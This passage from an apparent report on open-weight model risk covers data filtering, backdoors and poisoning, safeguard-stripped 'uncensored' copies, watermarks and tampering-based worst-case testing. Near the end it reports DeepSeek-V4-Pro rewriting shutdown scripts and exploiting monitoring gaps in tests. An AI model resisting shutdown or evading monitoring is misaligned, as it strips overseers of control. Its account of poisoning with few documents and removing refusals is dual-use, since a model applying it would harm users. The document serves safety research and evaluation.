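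The hardest decision is which knowledge to remove, because some of it has both good and dangerous uses. Research on how viruses infect cells, for example, is useful for both vaccines and weapons. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by using an existing exam to define risky knowledge. A company selling a model to hospitals and universities would have to decide document by document, and its customers would notice what was missing.

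### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Dangerous and useful knowledge are even harder to tell apart in cybersecurity, because fixing a flaw and exploiting it take much the same skill. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the two.

In October 2026, Moonshot AI tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models. According to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is a version of Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a commentary on the launch, that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and to security material in the general data used for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training. It removed both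 for the open release and kept the general programming tasks.

Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained with the security data left in. Each had three attempts at writing a working exploit for recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The version with the security data succeeded on 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released model on 81.0 per cent. Filtering doubled the failure rate, but the released model still succeeded on most tasks and did better than Kimi K3.

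Developers rarely publish a comparison like this. However, K3.1 Pro inherited whatever Kimi K3 had learned in pre-training, and Moonshot's filtering came later, so this is not a fair test of the approach in *Deep Ignorance*. The small effect could mean that the filter came too late, or that general programming skill is enough to write exploits. Finding out which would require filtering the training data for a model of this size from the beginning, which is expensive. Anyone who downloads the model can also put security tasks back into its training, though this would take a lot of computing power for a model this large.

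Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026). The company said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, especially those maintaining old software that rarely gets a security review.

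TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights appeared on Hugging Face in early November. The model's download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, considers that practically out of reach for a single consumer machine, but criminals can rent larger machines.

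An independent test followed on 8 December. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Kimi with Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model from June, on three cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* gives AISI's figures. Kimi completed the whole attack on one range in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference that could easily be luck. Kimi succeeded once on a harder version, and neither model completed the hardest range.

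Kimi refused none of the tasks, so the testers did not need to jailbreak or modify it. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack cost about $42 to run.

These results are consistent with Moonshot's stated aim. K3.1 Pro matched the best closed models of June, and its weights came out in November, within the four-to-seven-month gap that AISI had estimated in July. But staying behind the frontier does not make a model safe when the frontier is moving so quickly. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos 5 so that it could monitor and block dangerous requests, and five months later anyone with enough hardware could run a model about as good at these attacks with no such controls. AISI's comparison does not include the version of K3.1 Pro that kept its security data, so it can't show how much more dangerous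 the model would have been without the filter.

### Removable modules

Filtering keeps dangerous knowledge from every user, including vaccine researchers and security teams. A developer who wants to offer that knowledge to vetted customers but release a model without it would have to train at least part of the model twice. Some researchers have tried to get both versions from one training run by confining the dangerous knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can leave out of the release.

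*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* mentions one such method, gradient routing, which tries to separate a model's capabilities from the start of training. In a simplified version, the developer divides the weights into a general part, θ_G, and a removable module, θ_R. For each batch of text, training updates them by

θ_G′ = θ_G − η · m · ∇_G L

θ_R′ = θ_R − η · ∇_R L

This applies the fine-tuning rule separately to each part, with a switch m that is 1 for ordinary text and 0 for text a filter has flagged as dangerous. If a batch of flagged text would normally move a general weight from 0.50 to 0.48, the weight stays at 0.50 and only the module learns from the text. Before release, the developer deletes the module's weights, θ_R.

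The method needs a filter too, and is affected by the filter's mistakes. If the filter misses a dangerous document, m stays at 1 and the general weights learn from it. The general weights may also come to depend on the module during training and work less well without it. The module could also be stolen. It would be a much smaller file than the full model, and if a thief published it, anyone with a downloaded copy of the model could restore the missing knowledge.

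O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement for hosted models. Filtered models can still use information they are given, so the provider would filter the model and keep the sensitive material in a separate database that only trusted users can search. Every user would get the same filtered model, and the provider could change who has access to the database at any time. A downloaded copy would come without the database, but its user could build another from public papers.

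## Flaws and altered copies downstream

People modify published models to make new ones, called derivatives, and each derivative inherits much of what the original developer taught, left out and got wrong. Hugging Face hosted about 2.1 million public model repositories in October 2025. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found just over a million direct links there between a model and a derivative.

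Half of the derivatives are fine-tuned models, according to a conference presentation by Duan, Du and colleagues (2025). Another 33 per cent are adapters, small sets of extra weights used alongside the original ones. Compressed copies make up 10 per cent, and merges, which combine the weights of several models, make up 4 per cent.

### Why a fix does not reach the derivatives

Suppose that one weight in a flawed base model is 0.50, and someone's fine-tuning raises it to 0.53. The original developer then finds the flaw and publishes a corrected model in which the weight is 0.40. The fine-tuned model is a separate file, so its weight stays at 0.53. If θ stands for the flawed weights, c for the correction and δ for the change made by fine-tuning, then

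corrected base model = θ + c

existing derivative = θ + δ

The derivative still contains θ, so it keeps the flaw unless δ happens to remove it. Its owner could repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected base model. Adding c to the derivative's weights might also work, but the developer designed c for the original model, and it may interfere with δ. Either way, the owner has to hear about the flaw, do the work and publish a new version. Everyone who built on the derivative then has to do the same.

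Flaws are easier to trace in ordinary software than in derivative models. A program usually lists the packages it depends on in a machine-readable form, so people can search for every program that uses a faulty package. A derivative model contains an altered copy of its parent's weights, and often the only record of the connection is a note on its download page. The defects that TC260 warned about in 2025 can therefore persist in derivative models for years after they are fixed in the parent.

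### Accidental defects and backdoors

An accidental defect might be a tendency to flatter users or write insecure code. It appears whenever the model receives the kind of input that triggers it, so testers can find it if they think to look.

A backdoor is much harder to find by testing, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. The trigger can be a phrase or, as *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes, several fragments scattered through a conversation. Researchers have also used fine-tuning as the trigger, so the model behaves well until a customer fine-tunes it.

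An attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning the training data with documents that pair a trigger with the unwanted behaviour. Training lowers the loss on these documents as on any others, which makes the behaviour more likely after the trigger. Ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to weaken the association, and the model still behaves normally on ordinary text. An attacker who has a model's weights can also fine-tune a copy to contain a backdoor and upload it.

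### How few documents it takes

In October 2025 researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute showed that the number of poisoned documents in the training data matters much more than their percentage. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. This would make large models hard to poison, because 0.1 per cent of 260 billion tokens is 260 million tokens.

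The team, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make it write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable:

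perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token. Perplexity is 10 if every token has a probability of 0.1, and 200 if every token has a probability of 0.005. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger was followed by an increase in perplexity of more than 50.

A hundred poisoned documents were not enough to create the backdoor, but 250 worked at every model size, raising the perplexity of the output by over 200 when the trigger was present. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. The largest model had read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but it was no harder to poison. The extra clean text probably made little difference because it did not contain the trigger. Larger models also learn more from each example.

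The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

A backdoor that makes a model write gibberish is about the simplest kind, and a more complicated one may need more documents. The attacker also has to get the documents into the training set and past the developer's filters. If 250 documents were enough for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, they would make up about one token in 79 million, but this extrapolates a long way from a model with 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pre-training survive realistic safety training.

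### Backdoors after further training

In the same study, further pre-training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. How quickly it faded depended on how the poisoned documents had been mixed into the earlier training data.

*MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested a backdoor that made a model reveal its operator's private instructions. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, the attack still worked about 40 per cent of the time. The model scored 91.55 per cent on the new task, compared with 91.68 per cent for a model with no backdoor, so a customer who checked only its performance would not have noticed the backdoor.

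The most worrying result comes from *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu et al., October 2026), which studied models that developers adapt into software-engineering agents. It found that backdoors could stay active through both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Backdoors seemed to survive better when they were stronger to begin with, and when the harmless training pushed the weights in a compatible direction. The paper also showed that an attacker can make a backdoor more persistent before releasing the model.

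Fine-tuning weakens some backdoors, but it isn't a reliable way to clean a suspect model. It also gives poor protection against accidental defects, and can add new ones by making the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Looking for a backdoor

Someone looking for a backdoor usually knows neither the trigger nor what it does. Trying every possible phrase is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ sequences of just three tokens.

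Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner relies on models' tendency to memorise poisoned examples. It has the model generate text freely, looks for recurring fragments, and ranks them by how strangely the model reacts to them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls this a significant advance. In one test on six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code, the scanner recovered a working trigger for most of them. It may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

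The scanner also works only if the model produces traces of the poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

Another scanner, in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), sorts model files into backdoored, suspicious and clean. It labelled four of five backdoored files correctly, but marked the fifth and all 17 clean files as suspicious. It did not label any clean file backdoored, but with only 17 clean files, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 16 per cent, and the researchers had refined their rule on files from the same collection.

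Detection is easier once the trigger is known. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched language when a prompt contained a trigger. Some internal features separated these prompts from others almost perfectly. Suppressing a feature that detected the trigger did not necessarily stop the behaviour, but suppressing certain other features did. Such methods could help repair a model after someone has found its backdoor, but they are less useful for checking whether an unfamiliar model has one.

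### What testers have found in Chinese and American models

US government tests of Chinese open models have found weak safeguards and political censorship. In 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 would help develop cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models in the comparison. CAISI also found that the model may be more resistant to jailbreaks and hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. It had earlier found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese, at rates similar to those of a version of DeepSeek-R1.

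Derivatives can inherit these flaws, but none of them is a backdoor. Censorship that depends on the language of the question looks a little like one, but anybody can discover it by asking the same question in two languages.

Commercial tests suggest that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to its security. In July 2026, the security company F5 scored models on how well they resisted jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions planted in material that a model reads). Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 81 and GLM-5.2 scored 47, while the overall leader, Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet 5, scored 93. The gap between the two Chinese models was almost three times the gap between Qwen3.5 and Claude. CAISI's comparison was more favourable to GLM-5.2 than F5's, so the results depend a good deal on the test.

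American open models share the basic weakness. Meta's Llama models lost their refusals under tampering just as Alibaba's Qwen models did.

The studies of persistence and detection used backdoors that researchers planted themselves, so they show what an attacker could do, not what any company has done. Because scanners are so poor, a lack of discoveries is also only weak evidence that widely used models from either country are clean.

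American policy writing often treats these questions as one. A Just Security article calls for direct action to "degrade China's AI developers" and cites five CAISI reports that found security vulnerabilities and ideological alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Those reports are evidence of how the models behave, but much weaker evidence that anyone meant to sabotage foreign users, since a company in a hurry can also ship weak safeguards.

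A defence ministry can still reasonably worry that a rival government could order a company to plant a backdoor, and a Chinese ministry could have the same worry about an American model. CAISI's published scrutiny is one-sided here because its mandate includes looking for vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems. For most users, a more immediate risk may be an altered copy from an account they know nothing about.

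### Copies without safeguards

Some people alter models openly and advertise the result as "uncensored". In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from late 2025, Casper said that a keyword search on Hugging Face turned up some 7,000 models with their safeguards deliberately removed. A more careful count in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 original uncensored models between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed versions of them, most of which can run on ordinary computers.

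Together these make up well under 1 per cent of the models on Hugging Face, but their number is growing quickly. Before November 2025, people published about 89 new originals a month. Then someone released a tool that automated the work, and the rate rose to about 338 a month.

Of the altered models, 57 per cent are built on Western base models and 38 per cent on Chinese ones. The Chinese share of new altered models rose from 1 per cent in early 2024 to 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed near half. 10a Labs attributes the rise mainly to the wide availability of Qwen, so people who remove safeguards apparently choose base models for much the same reasons as other users.

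Copying makes these models hard to withdraw. At least 1,055 accounts produced originals, and 61 per cent of them published only one. Three accounts made 52 per cent of the compressed copies. One of the three, which made 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that further copies of its models remain elsewhere.

10a Labs also found 1,643 software projects that used or recommended uncensored models. It classed 25 per cent as explicitly malicious, built for purposes such as hacking or fraud. The largest group, at 37 per cent, was general chatbots. Some users presumably just want a model that refuses less. A language model sorted the projects without human checks, so the percentages are rough. The survey also left out private copies and Chinese platforms such as ModelScope, so the true number of altered models is probably higher.

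### Lost licence terms

Some developers forbid harmful uses in their licences, and those terms are supposed to apply to derivatives too. Xu and colleagues tested whether the terms were still visible in derivatives. They began with 1,916 models whose licences restricted use on ethical grounds, such as by forbidding surveillance or malware, and followed 133,812 descendants through up to ten steps of modification.

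The visible restrictions disappeared quickly. The share of descendants that still showed them halved about every 1.31 steps, which gives the curve

R(h) = 2^(−h/1.31)

where h is the number of steps from the original model. After two steps R is about 0.35, and after five it is about 0.07. A fine-tuned model that someone compresses and then merges with another is already three steps away, where the curve gives about 0.20.

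Xu and colleagues also asked how often the public record was good enough to tell which restrictions, if any, applied to a model. It was for 26 per cent of models after six steps, but for only 9 per cent after seven. They call seven steps the "governance horizon", the point at which at least 80 per cent of models can no longer be audited from public information. A company that wants to comply may still have legal obligations that it can't identify.

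Software licences kept more of their restrictions. When Xu and colleagues traced strict licences through Python packages, the average restrictiveness fell from 1.00 to 0.42 in two steps and then roughly levelled off. A derivative model inherits the original's abilities automatically through the weights, but it keeps the licence only if each new publisher restates it.

Even a visible use restriction may have little effect. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that these terms rest on copyright, and it is unclear whether copyright covers model weights. Henderson and Lemley, in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, describe frequent violations and little enforcement beyond suspended accounts. Many popular models have no such terms. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) lists Qwen, Mistral, IBM's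 Granite and Microsoft's Phi among the families whose open-source licences do not restrict behaviour.

### Watermarks

If a model's download page doesn't say where it came from, the text it writes may offer a clue. A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's output. In a common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary differently before each token, putting a fraction γ (gamma) of the tokens on a favoured list, and the model chooses from that list slightly more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the favoured tokens. For a text of T tokens, of which k are favoured, the test is

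z = (k − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of favoured tokens minus the number expected in ordinary text. The denominator is the standard deviation of the count in ordinary text, which is the usual size of its chance variation. Suppose a text of 200 tokens has 130 favoured tokens, with γ = 0.5. Ordinary text would have about 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07, so z is 30/7.07, or about 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 ordinary texts of this length would reach 130 by chance, but checking a million of them would still produce about a dozen false alarms.

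The provider of a closed model can watermark text by adding a pattern as the model generates it. Anyone running an open-weight model can skip that step, so its developer has to train the pattern into the weights. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) showed that this was possible, but that ordinary fine-tuning removed the pattern.

In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested five watermarks built into the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and none survived every kind of change to the model. One watermark trained the model to favour certain tokens, and another made small secret changes to its weights. For these two, the table shows the share of watermarked texts the researchers detected when the test was set to wrongly flag 5 per cent of unwatermarked text.

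| Change to the model | Favoured tokens | Secret weight changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| 500 steps of training on general text | 35% | 48% |
| 2,500 steps of training on general text | 22% | 29% |

Compression is meant to preserve a model's behaviour, so it also preserves the watermark. Fine-tuning on unmarked text, however, teaches the model to write without it. If the number of favoured tokens in the example fell from 130 to 110, z would be only 1.4, and ordinary text scores at least that high about one time in eleven.

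Newer watermarks may last longer. *MarkTune* (2025) reports one that is very robust to rewording and to changes in the weights. However, *OpenStamp* (2026) notes that after instruction training, a watermark can remain strong in general text but weaken in answers to instructions, which are the chatbot output people most want to trace.

### Fingerprints and ancestry

A fingerprint identifies a model rather than the text it produces. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) trains a model to give a particular answer to a secret prompt. The owner can then test a suspected copy by entering the prompt, even if the copy is running on someone else's server. The fingerprint is a harmless backdoor, and it reportedly survives extensive fine-tuning for the same reasons that harmful backdoors do. But if the prompt leaks, someone who has copied the model can train the answer away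 or block the prompt.

Developers can also hide a signature in a model's weights by adding small secret numbers to them, then checking later whether a suspect model's weights still contain the pattern. They need access to the suspect model's weights to check, which a company with a closed product won't provide. Distillation, or training a new model to imitate the old one's output, can defeat this kind of signature because the new model starts with fresh weights.

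A model's ancestry can be inferred without any preparation by the developer. Two models trained separately from random starting points end up with unrelated weights, while a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to its parent's. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests for whether two models were trained independently, and methods that reconstruct a family tree from the weights alone. These techniques could settle cases where a company doesn't say what its product is built on. For example, according to *Output derivatives clause* (Duan, 2026), the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 without disclosing it.

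The methods work best when a model has a single parent. Merged models have several, and existing tests can't measure how much each contributed. Distilled models may have a different structure from the original, which makes it impossible to compare their weights directly. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can also disguise its weights. Testing every pair among 2.1 million models would take about 2.3 trillion comparisons. Comparing each new upload with a few hundred popular base models would be far more manageable.

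Developers have so far shown little interest in tracing copies of their models. Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports of ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025 and found no mention of watermarks, fingerprints or any other way to do it.

### What hosting platforms can do

Hugging Face already scans uploads for malware and unsafe code. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) reports uploading several backdoored models to test these scans and then removing them. One model completed its scan without any warnings. The scanners worked as intended, but none of them looks for hidden behaviour.

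A platform could also check whether someone has altered a model's safety training. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) tries to do this by examining internal activity in 14 models with up to 9 billion parameters. Two models altered with nominally the same technique had different internal signatures, so a check designed for one kind of alteration might miss another.

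Removing models works to some extent. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, describe how Hugging Face took down a model that imitated Xi Jinping's singing. The company's staff cited a licence term from one of the projects the model was built on, which they read as forbidding the political use. Restrictions inherited from earlier projects can therefore matter when a platform chooses to enforce them.

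A few accounts make most of the compressed copies of uncensored models, so they are the obvious targets for action. But they also serve ordinary users. One of the three largest accounts had published more than 26,000 models, and only 6 per cent of its models were uncensored. Removing copies from one platform also leaves those on other platforms available.

Better records would help with flaws as well as licences. Xu and colleagues simulated three rules for models with missing licence information. Two of them filled in the terms from a model's ancestors. Neither moved the seven-step horizon when the platform enforced it for fewer than half of these models, because many families have no ancestor with clear terms to copy. The third rule worked better. It required every model to declare its terms, with restrictive ones as the default. At 75 per cent enforcement, it moved the horizon to about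 20 steps on average, although individual simulations ranged from 8 to more than 30.

Platforms could ask for the same kind of declaration about training data. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that training datasets are named for only 7.1 per cent of models on Hugging Face. If someone found poisoned documents in a popular dataset, the platform's records would not show which of the models without this information had been trained on it.

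If a platform had reliable records of which models were derived from which, it could respond to a flaw in a base model by warning the owner of every known derivative and anyone about to download one. This is the closest thing to a product recall that is possible with open weights, but it would miss private copies, and each owner would still have to decide whether to repair their model.

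## Testing the model an attacker would have

Nobody can reliably repair an open-weight model and all its derivatives after release, so the developer needs to know beforehand how dangerous the model could become in other people's hands. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an OpenAI study (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), criticises the usual practice in recent open-weight releases, where developers estimated possible harms by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. An attacker can easily remove those refusals.

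OpenAI gave gpt-oss-120b a set of long-answer questions covering the stages of creating a biological threat. The model scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI modified it as an attacker might, it beat the company's human-expert baseline of about 20 per cent. Only the second result shows what a capable attacker could get from the downloaded model.

### Worst-case capability

A test for open weights should estimate the model's worst-case capability:

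W(θ, B) = max C(m(θ)), over every modification m that costs at most B

Here θ is the released weights, m(θ) is the model after someone has modified it, and C is its score on some measure of dangerous capability. Modifications include fine-tuning, manipulating the model's internal activity, and adding prompts or software around it. The budget B covers everything the attacker needs, including computing time, data and skilled labour.

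Suppose a released model scores 5 out of 100. Removing its refusals costs $100 and raises the score to 60. Training it further on a dangerous subject costs $50,000 and raises the score to 68. A third method, which the testers haven't thought of, costs $20,000 and would raise it to 75. An attacker with $50,000 could reach 75, which is W, but the testers will report 68.

Testers can try only some of the possible modifications, so a test gives only a lower bound on W. Even that bound depends on accurate scoring. The reported score can be too high if the training data included the test questions or if testers report the highest of many noisy results.

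### What prompting misses

Most safety tests search for prompts that make a model misbehave, but they can't try every prompt, because there are more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with tampering. It draws on the safety engineering principle that a critical system should withstand more stress in testing than anyone expects it to face in use.

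The researchers used five prompt-based methods and six kinds of tampering to attack each of 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had undergone unlearning of risky biology. The table gives scores on the biology part of WMDP for the best version from each of five of the eight unlearning methods. The original model scored 70 per cent, and guessing scores 25 per cent.

| Unlearning method | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering |
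|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Someone who tested representation rerouting only with prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was almost gone, but tampering restored nearly all of it. TAR resisted tampering best, but the model it was applied to had trouble producing fluent text.

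All the unlearning methods that left the model useful failed within 16 steps of fine-tuning. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points.

Tampering tests can also help testers anticipate what undiscovered prompts could do. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then ran a prompt attack it had kept secret from outside researchers, and fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 models. A tampering test therefore usually gives a cautious estimate of what prompting could achieve, which makes it useful for closed models too. It also took less computation than the strongest prompt attacks.

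All 65 models came from one fairly small Llama model, and other models may behave differently. Tampering is also not always more effective than prompting. On the original Llama, which had nothing to recover, the best prompt attack raised the score to 75 per cent, while the best tampering attack raised it to 71. Since W is a maximum over every method, testers should try both.

### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much danger a model's refusals conceal. An ideal test would ask for real help with weapons and have experts check the answers, but no such test was publicly available, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. The researchers multiplied two simpler measures instead:

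effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of WMDP questions the model gets right. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests it agrees to answer. The safety gap is the model's effective dangerous capability without its safeguards minus its effective dangerous capability as released.

In the Llama 3 family, accuracy on biology rose from about 55 per cent for the model with 1 billion parameters to about 85 per cent for the one with 405 billion. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but compliance went from under 5 per cent in most models to as much as 95 per cent. If the smallest and largest models both moved between those two rates, the figures would be:

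| | As released | Safeguards removed | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The two models look about equally safe as released, but the larger one can give much more dangerous help once somebody removes its refusals. The gap in safety between the released and modified versions therefore widens with size. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. One exception was Llama-3.3-70B, which complied with dangerous requests much more often than the other models as released.

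The measure is crude. A model that guessed every answer would still get a quarter of the questions right, so at 95 per cent compliance its effective dangerous capability would be 0.24. The exam questions are also harmless, and a model may be worse at answering dangerous ones. Fine-tuning also lowered the quality of the model's answers to ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, although the loss was smaller in larger models and a second way of removing refusals avoided it almost entirely.

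The safety gap corresponds to W for an attacker with a small budget, who removes the model's refusals and uses the knowledge it already contains. An attacker with a larger budget could also train the model to add knowledge.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to estimate what that richer attacker could do before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed a technically expert group with good data and millions of dollars of computing time, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They made one version of the model that almost never refused but kept its general abilities, then tried to make others as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI has not released any of these versions.

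The researchers compared the results with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and of OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse. They also had a fixed threshold from OpenAI's internal rules, which define "High" capability in biology as enough to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that threshold.

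| Biology test | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten practical knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long-answer questions on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting experiments | Worse | Clearly better |

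The modified model improved in biology partly because it no longer refused requests and partly because it was more capable. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. In separate tests with the non-profit SecureBio, its average score was about the same as o3's and three to five points above DeepSeek R1's.

Some of these margins are narrow. On the test of practical knowledge, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts gpt-oss-120b 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, while Wallace and colleagues put their modified version one point above o3. The best models on that test came within five points of the estimated score for human experts. Some of OpenAI's tests had margins of error of several points, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is more capable.

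The extra training achieved little in cybersecurity. The modified model's score on professional-level hacking puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. On simulated networks, none of the models succeeded without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early.

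Wallace and colleagues also considered an attacker who keeps trying. They estimated that solving three quarters of the professional puzzles would take 367 attempts at each. A well-funded group searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk being discovered.

The study also gave some evidence on filtering training data. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pre-training data and roughly halved the share of several other biological datasets. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model whose biological data had not been halved, not to refuse requests. The two then did about equally well on biology, so the halving, a milder measure than filtering, apparently gave little protection.

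OpenAI's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High capability in either field, even after this training. OpenAI says it also examined whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, and found that another open model already scored about as well on most tests. Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

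OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release, but it was fairly candid about what its study might have missed. The training data was small and covered some skills poorly, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The tools around the model were simple. An attacker might also gain from training the model for longer on the biology that OpenAI had filtered out. The other open models did not get the same treatment, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

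### DeepSeek-V4-Pro without its guardrails

DeepSeek commissioned a broader outside test of V4-Pro. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in November, compares an updated version of the model with its predecessor, V4 Pro 0424, and with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the fee did not depend on them. Three of the assessment's five authors also contributed to a risk framework that Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, whose GLM 5.3 is one of the models compared.

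The assessment covers cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In all five areas, V4-Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models. It could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some tests, and Concordia AI thinks it may reduce the knowledge people need for tasks such as laboratory troubleshooting.

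In the most widely reported result, V4-Pro without added guardrails, which is the version people download, rewrote the scripts meant to shut it down in 40 per cent of the relevant cases. With guardrails, it did so in 12 per cent.

Stan's *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (2026) framed the assessment around escape. Rewriting a script in a test falls short of that, and Concordia AI found that the model had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long. In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had reported similar findings from a Chinese safety group. DeepSeek's latest model had stronger controls than earlier ones, but it could still disable shutdown software and exploit gaps in monitoring.

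When Concordia AI adapted its jailbreaks to V4-Pro's responses, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the subject. Guardrails restored between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest improvement in biology. With guardrails on, V4-Pro was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, so much of its safety in practice depends on whoever hosts it.

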